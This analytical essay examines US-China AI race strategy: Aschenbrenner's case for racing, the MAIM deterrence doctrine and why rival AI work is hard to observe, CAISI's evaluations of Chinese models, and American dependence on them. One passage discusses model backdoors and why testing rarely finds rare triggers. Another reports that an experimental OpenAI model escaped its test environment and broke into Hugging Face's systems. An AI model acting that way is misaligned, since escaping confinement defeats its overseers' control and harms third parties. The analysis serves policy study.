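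The two papers therefore differ mainly over how surely the best performer wins, though enmity and µ matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low in the early years of a technology, when nobody knows which methods will work, and high near the end. If they are right, publishing the gap is fairly safe in a young field and becomes more dangerous as the goal nears. Aschenbrenner expects a very close finish, in which a few months of extra progress could settle the outcome. In such a finish, these models favour secrecy if the two countries are nearly level.

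Yet his bargain with China depends on China knowing that it has lost. *The IAEA Solution* models a similar pact, in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In that model too, the size of the gap affects whether the rivals can avoid a race. Publishing a large American lead helps make the bargain possible, but publishing a small one may speed up the race. A government that published only large leads would still reveal the small ones, because rivals would take its silence to mean that the race was close.

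Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with two historical examples. They argue that the Soviet boasts described earlier convinced the United States that it was far behind and led it to rush its missile programme, and that credible disclosure might have prevented this. Their example of harmful publicity is Sputnik, which revealed a small Soviet lead and set off the space race. Both examples come from the same Soviet rocket programme at the same time, so they show how the model might apply but do little to test it.

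Neither paper covers the case where only one side knows how large the gap is. This would happen if American officials tested Chinese models and kept the results secret, leaving China to guess. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying and voluntary disclosure for later work. They also assume that both sides agree about how decisive the race is. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives a reason to doubt this assumption: what one side regards as sensible hedging may look like aggression to the other.

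### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that Aschenbrenner's own assumptions count against a race. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and if states care most about survival, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers. They argue that it also makes loss of control over the AI more likely and threatens liberal democracy at home. The danger of war is hard for Aschenbrenner to dismiss, because he expects strong incentives to attack a rival's data centres before it pulls away for good. A larger lead may therefore make the follower more fearful, even as it gives the leader more time to build safely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

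Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers shared restraint to racing alone, and races only because it fears that the other will. Winning a reckless race would be worth little to a government that then lost control of the AI, so on this view both sides could hold back if each had good enough evidence of the other's restraint.

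*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a formal reply. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows progress, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure, so the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. But this definition leaves out the damage from a disaster. The paper justifies the omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future. Governments that expected to lose control of AI soon would have less reason to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead looks for the levels of cost at which pausing or racing becomes a state's better option.

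Aschenbrenner's own, stronger reply is that an agreement would collapse even if both governments wanted it, because a few months of secret work could give one of them dominance. By contrast, he argues, arms control in the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons and could gain little by secretly building more. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that have agreed to slow down. If rivals can see a company's progress only after it deploys a model, a longer delay before deployment lets the company build a larger lead in secret, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive.

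*Against Aschenbrenner* also complains that talk of a race for national survival helps bring about the dangerous world it claims to describe. The missile gap gives this some support, because a false estimate of Soviet missiles strengthened the case for a real American build-up. But a warning can encourage a race and still be correct about the rival, so the complaint is a reason to check the estimate rather than do without one.

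Secret work most threatens an agreement that is monitored only through public releases. Inspectors inside the laboratories could detect a breach much sooner, and they could also give Aschenbrenner's project a better estimate of its lead. CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models involved nothing close to such access, and covered only models that their developers had already launched.

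## Superintelligence Strategy: detecting a rival's bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on a government detecting, early enough to act, that a rival is close to building AI that could dominate everyone. Its doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is stable only if both the United States and China can do this. Aschenbrenner's plan depends instead on the gap between American and Chinese AI.

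### From espionage to sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors start from two bad outcomes. If a rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it, every country is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to disarm or subjugate the others. Promises of good behaviour offer little reassurance. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not comfort Russia.

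Most AI projects are not destabilising in this sense. The clearest example of one that would be is an *intelligence recursion*, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if research as a whole went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. An appendix lists autonomous AI research among the "critical capabilities", alongside expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack.

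A government that fears such a project would escalate in steps, which gives the rival chances to back down. It would begin with espionage, to find out what the rival is building and where. It could then turn to covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with a model's training so that it performs badly. The next steps are open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then physical attacks on the data centres themselves, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary. As a last resort, the government could threaten things unrelated to AI.

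The threat restrains both sides because each can carry it out. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. A government that expects its own bid for dominance to fail has less reason to make one. Under MAIM, states threaten to act before a rival achieves dominance, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack.

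How reliable the threat has to be depends on the prize. Suppose that a bid costs *K*, would bring *V* if it succeeded, and has a probability *q* of being stopped. The bid is worth making whenever

(1 − *q*) × *V* > *K*

If the prize is a hundred times the cost of a bid, rivals have to stop more than 99 per cent of bids to make bidding unprofitable. The chance of stopping a bid, *q*, is the chance of noticing the project multiplied by the chance that sabotage then works. If both are 90 per cent, *q* is only 81 per cent.

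David Abecassis makes a similar objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expects sabotage only to delay a project, since developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit. Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The arithmetic supports him, because if a failed bid also brought a punishment as large as the prize, rivals would need to stop only about half of all bids to deter them. But carrying out the punishment would probably mean war.

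### A threshold is not a ranking

MAIM requires a government to measure how near a rival is to a recursion or some other dangerous capability, which is different from the rival's rank in AI. A rival weeks from a recursion would be an emergency even for the world leader in AI. If the leader itself were still years from one, its competitors would have a commercial problem. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in TIME by the same three authors, describes the emergency as a nation "on the cusp of wielding superintelligent AI".

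They also give some weight to rank. The article's example is a China that has overtaken American laboratories and reached that cusp, and the paper predicts that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

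Suppose China is three months behind when an American laboratory starts a recursion that makes research ten times faster. By the time China reaches the same point three months later, the American laboratory has made as much progress as it would have in 30 months at the old rate. If China then starts its own recursion, it is still three months behind, but that lag now represents ten times as much progress. Neither a ranking nor a lag measured in months would change. The example assumes that the speed-up is immediate and doesn't fade, which favors Hendrycks and Khoja's argument.

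A threshold set at "fully autonomous" research may also be too late. Suppose AI systems do a share *a* of the research instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. If the tasks have to follow one another, research as a whole goes 1 / (1 − *a*) times as fast. It goes twice as fast with half the work automated, and ten times as fast with 90 per cent automated. The tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and his co-authors could therefore arrive while people still did a tenth of the work, and a developer could truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous.

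MIRI's essay calls this kind of problem "salami slicing", in which a state makes many small advances, none of which clearly justifies a response. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. If he is right, the dangerous moment may never come, but a government would also never reach a point where it could be confident that sabotage was justified.

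### What the paper asks governments to find out

The intelligence gathering that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is mostly ordinary spying. They suggest that states identify rivals' projects and collect information on "the professional activities of AI developers' scientists". They think spying on most AI companies would be easy, because an agency would need only one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a messaging program that many offices use.

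Superintelligence Strategy also calls for inspections. The threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them, "so they need not rely on espionage alone to decide whether maiming is justified". The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly overhead to check for hidden military deployments. Later, AI systems might do the inspecting. They could read a laboratory's code on the premises and report only whether the laboratory was following the rules, without revealing commercial or military secrets.

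Superintelligence Strategy discusses government testing of AI models in a different section, on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, where it also notes the government's lack of expertise. Its proposed metric for deterrence is the number of zero-days, undiscovered software flaws that a state could use in an attack, rather than the scores of rivals' models. So the paper asks for spies, inspectors and means of sabotage, and for model testing mainly as a protection against misuse.

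A reader can reasonably infer that MAIM also needs government evaluators, though Superintelligence Strategy does not say so explicitly. An intelligence agency that obtained a Chinese laboratory's internal messages would need people who could distinguish a recursion from an unusually busy period of ordinary research. Evaluators who had tested the best American systems would be good candidates, but government has few of them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that a handful of companies still held most of the technical expertise in advanced AI.

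### The observability objection

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither country can see enough of the other's work for MAIM to be safe. The full objection combines several claims of unequal strength.

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but the decisive advance may be a new algorithm, a new model design or a better way of learning from data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models and reportedly surprised senior officials in two administrations. R1 shows that outsiders can miss such progress, but it was not a bid for dominance, and DeepSeek published it. Better algorithms also reduce the need for hardware without removing it.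 If a recursion needs 100,000 chips and a new method makes it ten times more efficient, it will still need 10,000 chips, and analysts will have to look for a much smaller data centre.

A datacenter used in a bid for dominance may not look unusual, because the chips that answer customers' questions can also run AI researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and want states to coordinate so that nobody attacks "datacenters that merely run consumer-facing AI services". Arnold describes how American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The work may also be spread over many sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone. The difficulty of telling what a datacenter is used for seems to be the strongest part of the objection,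 since even perfect satellite pictures of a building do not show what its computers are calculating.

The developer may also never release the system. A company has to show customers its product, but a state that wants dominance can use its best AI in secret. Under MAIM it has a strong reason to do so, because rivals may sabotage a system they know about. Arnold expects governments to spread false information that makes them seem less advanced than they are. Khrushchev did the opposite when he boasted about his missiles, so analysts who learned from the missile gap to discount a rival's boasts would also have to question signs that a rival is behind.

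Finally, a government may have too little time to detect a recursion and respond. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which an AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. Abecassis thinks that a recursion might take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If spies need four months to confirm a recursion, one that takes six months leaves the government two months to climb the escalation ladder, while one that takes three weeks is over before the government learns of it. These estimates are all forecasts, and the case for MAIM depends heavily on the longer ones.

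A government that cannot see a rival's AI work clearly may miss a real recursion until the rival is dominant, or it may sabotage a harmless project and start a war. Trying harder to avoid one error makes the other more likely. Each government knows that the other faces the same choice, so each may want to strike first. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's commentary on the strategy, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". According to Mazarr, the three also doubted that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

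More spying might reveal more about a rival's progress, but an agent who can read a laboratory's files to check for an intelligence recursion can also copy the methods in them, and the laboratory cannot tell which the agent came to do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security in the main laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to become secure against China as well. That would prevent China from observing American progress and end the mutual observation on which MAIM depends.

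Inspections would avoid much of this, but MIRI's essay argues that the plan for obtaining them is circular. Superintelligence Strategy proposes that states win inspections by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses a line. Without inspections, they cannot tell whether the rival has crossed it, so the threat is weak.

### The replies

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 in AI Frontiers, which had also published Arnold's article. Hendrycks is the outlet's editor-in-chief, and the centre he directs funds it. He and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence has these dangers, with or without MAIM. They say governments would spy on one another and prepare sabotage anyway, and that agreed steps, continuing talks and inspections would at least give the conflict some order.

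This is a fair reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful world. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race, also grants that both a race and deterrence raise the risk of escalation. But it adds that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone will always be unaware of it. A leader who had never heard of the doctrine might mistake the first act of covert sabotage for the start of a war. The reply also does not show that governments can recognise a recursion.

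Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example leaves out the problem of detection. The United States can be vague about how it would respond to a blackout because everyone would know that one had happened, but the government might be unsure whether a recursion was happening.

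Abecassis would solve this by moving the line to something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. This would make monitoring practical, but states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and the regime would prevent all advanced AI development instead of deterring only the most dangerous form. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that inspections could support earlier lines if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence. They also argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

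RAND's researchers have since turned to plans that rely less on catching the rival in time. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) likewise recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. Both plans would make sabotage harder and so weaken MAIM. They still need intelligence, but a wrong estimate does less damage if no one intends to bomb a data centre because of it. Mazarr wants the greatest possible knowledge of Chinese AI and expects it to become more important than reports on foreign armed forces.

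### Equal public models, unequal secret ones

Suppose countries A and B each release a model, and government evaluators find that both solve 60 per cent of a set of difficult programming tasks. A has nothing better, but B has an unreleased system that solves 95 per cent and has been running B's AI research without human direction for two months. A ranking of public models would show the countries as level, although by MAIM's standard A should already be escalating against B.

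A learns from the tests that B can build a model at least as good as the one it released, and that anyone with access to that model can use its abilities for good or harm. If the weights are open, A's evaluators can also examine the model's size and design. These findings set a minimum for B's ability but not a maximum. More careful testing of the released model would not help, because the secret system is a different model.

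A can look for other signs:

- **Computing power.** Satellite pictures, electricity use and chip purchases indicate how much capacity B has. If B has 100,000 advanced chips and its public models account for 40,000, then 60,000 need an explanation. A new cloud service would be one.
- **Spending.** Large purchases with no matching income may point to a state project. Much of the money goes on chips, though, so this evidence partly repeats the first kind.
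- **Staff.** Well-known researchers may stop publishing or move to a closed site. A laboratory might also stop hiring researchers once AI systems do their work. Ordinary commercial secrecy could explain the silence, and a shortage of money the lack of hiring.
- **Espionage.** An agent or an intercepted message can reveal what the chips are doing and who, or what, is doing the research. Only inspection would show this as directly.

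The table uses invented figures to show how such evidence might add up if A's analysts start by giving a secret recursion in B a probability of 5 per cent. The weight of the evidence in each row depends on how much more often analysts would see it if the secret system existed than if it didn't.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if B has the system | Chance if B does not | Probability of a secret system afterwards |
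|---|---|---|---|
| Equal public scores | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Far more chips than public models need | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Leading researchers stop publishing | 60% | 20% | 39% |
| Spy reports automated research | 50% | 2% | 94% |

The equal scores are not evidence about whether B has a secret system, because B would release the same model either way. They would be some evidence against one if a secret system usually led to a better public model, for instance because B used it to train better products. B could still hide the system by holding those products back.

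The 94 per cent figure also depends on uncertain assumptions. The calculation treats each sign as independent, but a secret military contract could explain both the extra chips and the silent researchers. If the silence added no further evidence, the final figure would be 84 per cent. If the silence still counted but false spy reports turned up in 10 per cent of innocent cases instead of 2, the figure would fall from 94 to 76 per cent. Even at 94 per cent, about one attack in 17 would hit a country that had no such system.

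Testing would become useful again if A's spies stole the secret model. Evaluators could then find out whether it could do research by itself, but they would need other sources to learn whether B was using it that way. B would have good reason to see the theft as part of A's own bid for dominance.

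## The AI Action Plan: rival models as products in the American economy

A Chinese model can worry American officials because many American companies have built products on it, even if it isn't part of any bid for dominance. On the summary page of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration announces a race for "global dominance" in AI but expects the economic gains to come from using the technology. It therefore cares who uses Chinese models as well as how capable they are.

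### The instructions to CAISI

Four instructions to CAISI bear on foreign AI. They are scattered through the plan, whose full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an online collection of AI policy documents:

- CAISI should lead the evaluation of frontier systems for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers. The risks include cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
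- It should assess "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from the use of "adversaries'" AI in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, including possible backdoors. These evaluations should cover the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- It should study how far Chinese frontier models follow "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and publish evaluations "as appropriate".
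- It should work with the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and two White House bodies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects that may affect national security.

The AI Action Plan orders spying on foreign AI projects, or at least gives it priority. This is the part of the plan closest to what the other two plans need. The White House placed it in a section on encouraging Americans to adopt AI and did not specify what CAISI would contribute. In the same section, it tells the Defense Department to keep comparing how much American and foreign armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. It calls these comparisons "AI net assessments", although they measure adoption rather than how a conflict would go.

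The plan mentions publishing results about Chinese models only in its instruction on censorship. CAISI's public comparisons of performance and cost therefore go beyond what the plan requires, though it does not forbid them.

The White House also argues for testing American models on the grounds that, while the United States leads, their risks are "likely to be a preview" of what rivals will soon have. On this reasoning, safety tests of American models also show what risks Chinese models will probably pose soon.

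The second instruction differs most from the other plans. Under it, CAISI is to examine American exposure, as defined in the earlier formula for threat, and a rival's capability is only one part of that work. A mediocre Chinese model used in half of American hospitals could matter more than a brilliant one that no American used. The White House has the same concern about allies, and wants to export American chips, models and software to them so that rivals cannot make them "dependent on foreign adversary technology".

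### Dependence, influence and backdoors

Politicians often combine several dangers in one claim. In *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, says that Chinese models are trained under a censorship regime and "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" that put data and businesses at risk. Showing that a model is censored takes different evidence from showing that it introduces vulnerabilities or that these put data and businesses at risk.

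*Dependence* means that a user could not give up a product, or lose access to later versions of it, without serious harm. Heavy use alone does not show this, since a company may use a model all day and be able to replace it in a week. Better evidence would be how long companies would need to switch, how much the substitutes cost and how much worse they perform.

American companies that use Chinese open-weight models depend less on the supplier than they do with most foreign technology. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can run these models and sell access to them, as Amazon and Microsoft do. Alibaba could not switch off a copy of its Qwen model that an American company already had. It could refuse to release the next version, which might be nearly as bad because models become outdated within months.

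*Influence* means that a model shifts people's beliefs or decisions towards the Chinese government's positions. Evaluators can ask Chinese and American models the same political questions and compare the answers, as CAISI has done. To show an effect on Americans, they would also need evidence that people encounter such answers in real products and change their minds as a result. A customer-service agent that handles refunds, for example, rarely has to discuss Taiwan. Bias could be subtler in a model that helps a company choose suppliers, and testers could look for it by swapping Chinese and American company names in otherwise identical bids.

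A *backdoor* is a hidden feature that makes a model behave maliciously when it meets a particular trigger. To prove that a model has one, investigators would need to find the trigger and show that the harmful behaviour occurs only when the trigger is present. They would also have to show that somebody put the backdoor there on purpose. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. This is suspicious, but it could be an accident of training. The weakness to agent hijacking that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models is not a backdoor, because any criminal can exploit it.

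Clean test results are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

Another worry is that Americans' data will end up in China, but that risk depends mostly on where the model runs. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China specialist Samm Sacks argues that the safety question is "who owns and operates" the server, regardless of who made the model. A company that runs Qwen on its own machines doesn't have to send any data to Alibaba.

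### How much Americans use Chinese models

In September 2025 NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. This is compatible with DeepSeek's lag in adoption, because a product can grow fast from a low base and still be small. But neither finding shows how much Americans used DeepSeek, and a student's experiment and a copy that serves a million customers can each count as one download.

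CAISI's next figures, by contrast, showed low uptake of a Chinese model. In its first month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10 per cent as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had in its first month, and less than 5 per cent as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to NIST. These figures imply that R1, which had caused such alarm, had at most half as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss.

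Low uptake of one version was a poor predictor of uptake of the next. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, released Composer 2, a model it later admitted it had built on Kimi K2.5.

By the summer the numbers were much larger. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American token requests there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes.) If "most" refers to the requests, Chinese models handled between 30 and 60 per cent of the American total. Across OpenRouter's customers in all countries, Chinese models accounted for close to 60 per cent of tokens, nearly three times their share in January, according to *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of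 Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel).

These shares are hard to generalize to the whole economy. OpenRouter's data omit companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, so they could "drastically understate" Chinese use, as the congressional investigators who collected the American figure warned. The data also omit everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which would overstate the Chinese share. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most.

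A model's share of tokens can also differ from its share of spending. Suppose Chinese models handle half of all tokens at a tenth of the American price. They would receive about 9 per cent of what customers spend, or about 3 per cent at a thirtieth of the price. An official worried about American companies' revenue would look at spending. To judge dependence, an official would want to know which tasks would stop if the Chinese models disappeared, and neither share measures that.

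### The House investigation

The American figure comes from a report that the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. The press release had a blunt title, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees took documents and briefings from three companies:

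| Company | Use of Chinese models | What it told the committees |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen, in a customer-service agent | Proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" |
| Anysphere | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as the base for Composer 2 | It would explore phasing out Chinese models |
| DoorDash | Moonshot's Kimi, for some tasks in an internal system | It treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted |

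All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, though Uren notes that the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run an open-weight model itself. A model with a low price per token can still cost more overall if it needs more tokens or fails more often. In 2025 CAISI found one American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best for similar results.

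The case studies show why companies choose Chinese models, but they are weaker evidence that companies depend on them. The committees wrote to companies already known to use Chinese models, so the three cases cannot represent American business. Cursor's plan suggests that a determined company can stop using these models, but Cursor is unusually well placed to do so. SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* explains. A small company without its own model might find it much harder to stop.

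The committees compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications companies. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The committees think Chinese models could be a worse problem because anyone can download a model, alter it, rename it and put it into another product without revealing where it came from.

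Some American allies already build on Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, was partly funded by the Japanese government. Outsiders discovered from its configuration files that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's main national model uses Qwen.

The comparison with Huawei works well for price and for how a product spreads before governments react, but less well for how hard the product is to remove. Replacing telephone equipment means sending engineers to thousands of masts, whereas the committees estimate that replacing a model would take "months of work". However, software that a Chinese model wrote may remain in a company's products after the company changes models, and someone would have to check it if a backdoor were discovered.

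The committees also argue that China wants other countries to depend on its AI. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. This is decent evidence of intent, but the committees offer less evidence about the security of the models themselves. They warn that ordinary evaluations may miss dangerous behaviour, which Uren calls "a bit handwavy" because the same is true of any AI system.

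Some of the danger attributed to Chinese models does not depend on what American companies buy. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Hackers could keep using DeepSeek even if every American company stopped.

The committees made 12 recommendations, including systematic evaluation of Chinese models, a ban on them in federal contract work and an American open-weight programme (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). In the Action Plan, the White House had already called for leading American open models but left developers to decide whether to release them. Sixteen months later, the committees found no American alternative at the price and performance customers wanted, and better tests of Chinese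 models would not supply one.

### Is this trade promotion?

The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, also promotes American AI, and under the Action Plan it must organise AI packages for export. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statement on the DeepSeek evaluation read like marketing. "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", he said, and this weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

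Lutnick's inference does not follow, because a product can be slow or expensive without being dangerous. He also applies findings about three models from one Chinese company to all foreign AI, which would include a French model that CAISI had not tested. A critic can fairly conclude that he was using a security evaluation to sell American products.

Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, observes that citing national security is one way to get American companies to stop using Chinese models, whose low prices are taking business from American laboratories while they prepare to sell shares to the public. In November 2026 officials were considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without a ban, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing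 US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*.

China's Commerce Ministry made a similar complaint in September 2026 about American accusations of distillation (training one model on another's outputs), rather than about CAISI's tests. Its spokesperson accused Washington of using security agencies to serve private commercial interests, according to the National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry added that American developers distil Chinese models too. Its own obvious commercial interest makes it a poor judge of the matter, but the complaint could still be true.

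The best reply is that buyers need the information whatever the motive for producing it. If an agent built on DeepSeek is much easier to hijack, Airbnb's engineers should want to know, even if Lutnick welcomes the finding. CAISI's findings also don't always help American sellers. In December 2025 it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had improved on the best open-weight models and censored relatively little in English, which a department interested only in sales would presumably not have published.

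This reply is convincing for tests of security and reliability, which buyers can use to choose a model. It is less convincing for download counts, from which buyers can learn little about a model's safety. But officials need those counts to judge dependence, so collecting them is not in itself trade promotion.

Buyers would also need equally thorough tests of American models. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* gives an example from July 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with models hosted by other companies, but they blocked the work. It then used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

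## The capability gap expressed in months

In May 2026, NIST's CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released that April, was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. Officials can use a lag in months more easily than percentages, and Aschenbrenner also measures the American lead in months. But a benchmark only counts how many tasks a model solves, and CAISI has to make some debatable choices to convert that count into months.

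### From test results to one score

In December 2025, CAISI was still reporting only percentages. The table shows some of the figures NIST published for Kimi K2 Thinking, with DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 for comparison.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 36.7% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| Cybench | Cyber | 40.0% | 40.0% | 73.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 54.8% | 56.2% | 63.0% |
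| GPQA | Science | 79.3% | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 86.2% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 77.6% | 84.3% | 91.9% |

K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but solved little more than half as many Cybench hacking tasks. NIST judged it only a modest improvement on V3.1. These figures don't establish whether the Chinese models were three months or a year behind.

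For V4 Pro, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains and combined them into one score per model.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
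| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **Combined score** | | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hard "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately insecure program. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults that users have reported in real software. FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond contain expert-level science questions, and the mathematics tests come from school and university competitions.

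CAISI combines the results with *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams in which students answer questions of unequal difficulty. It uses the simplest version:

*p*<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)

- *i* stands for a model and *j* for a task.
- *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that model *i* solves task *j*.
- θ<sub>i</sub> (theta) is the model's ability.
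- δ<sub>j</sub> (delta) is the task's difficulty.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has an even chance of solving it. CAISI doesn't know either value beforehand, so it estimates them by finding the values that best fit a table of how 35 models did on the tasks in 16 benchmarks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The extra benchmarks are mostly older ones, which let CAISI compare models from different years.

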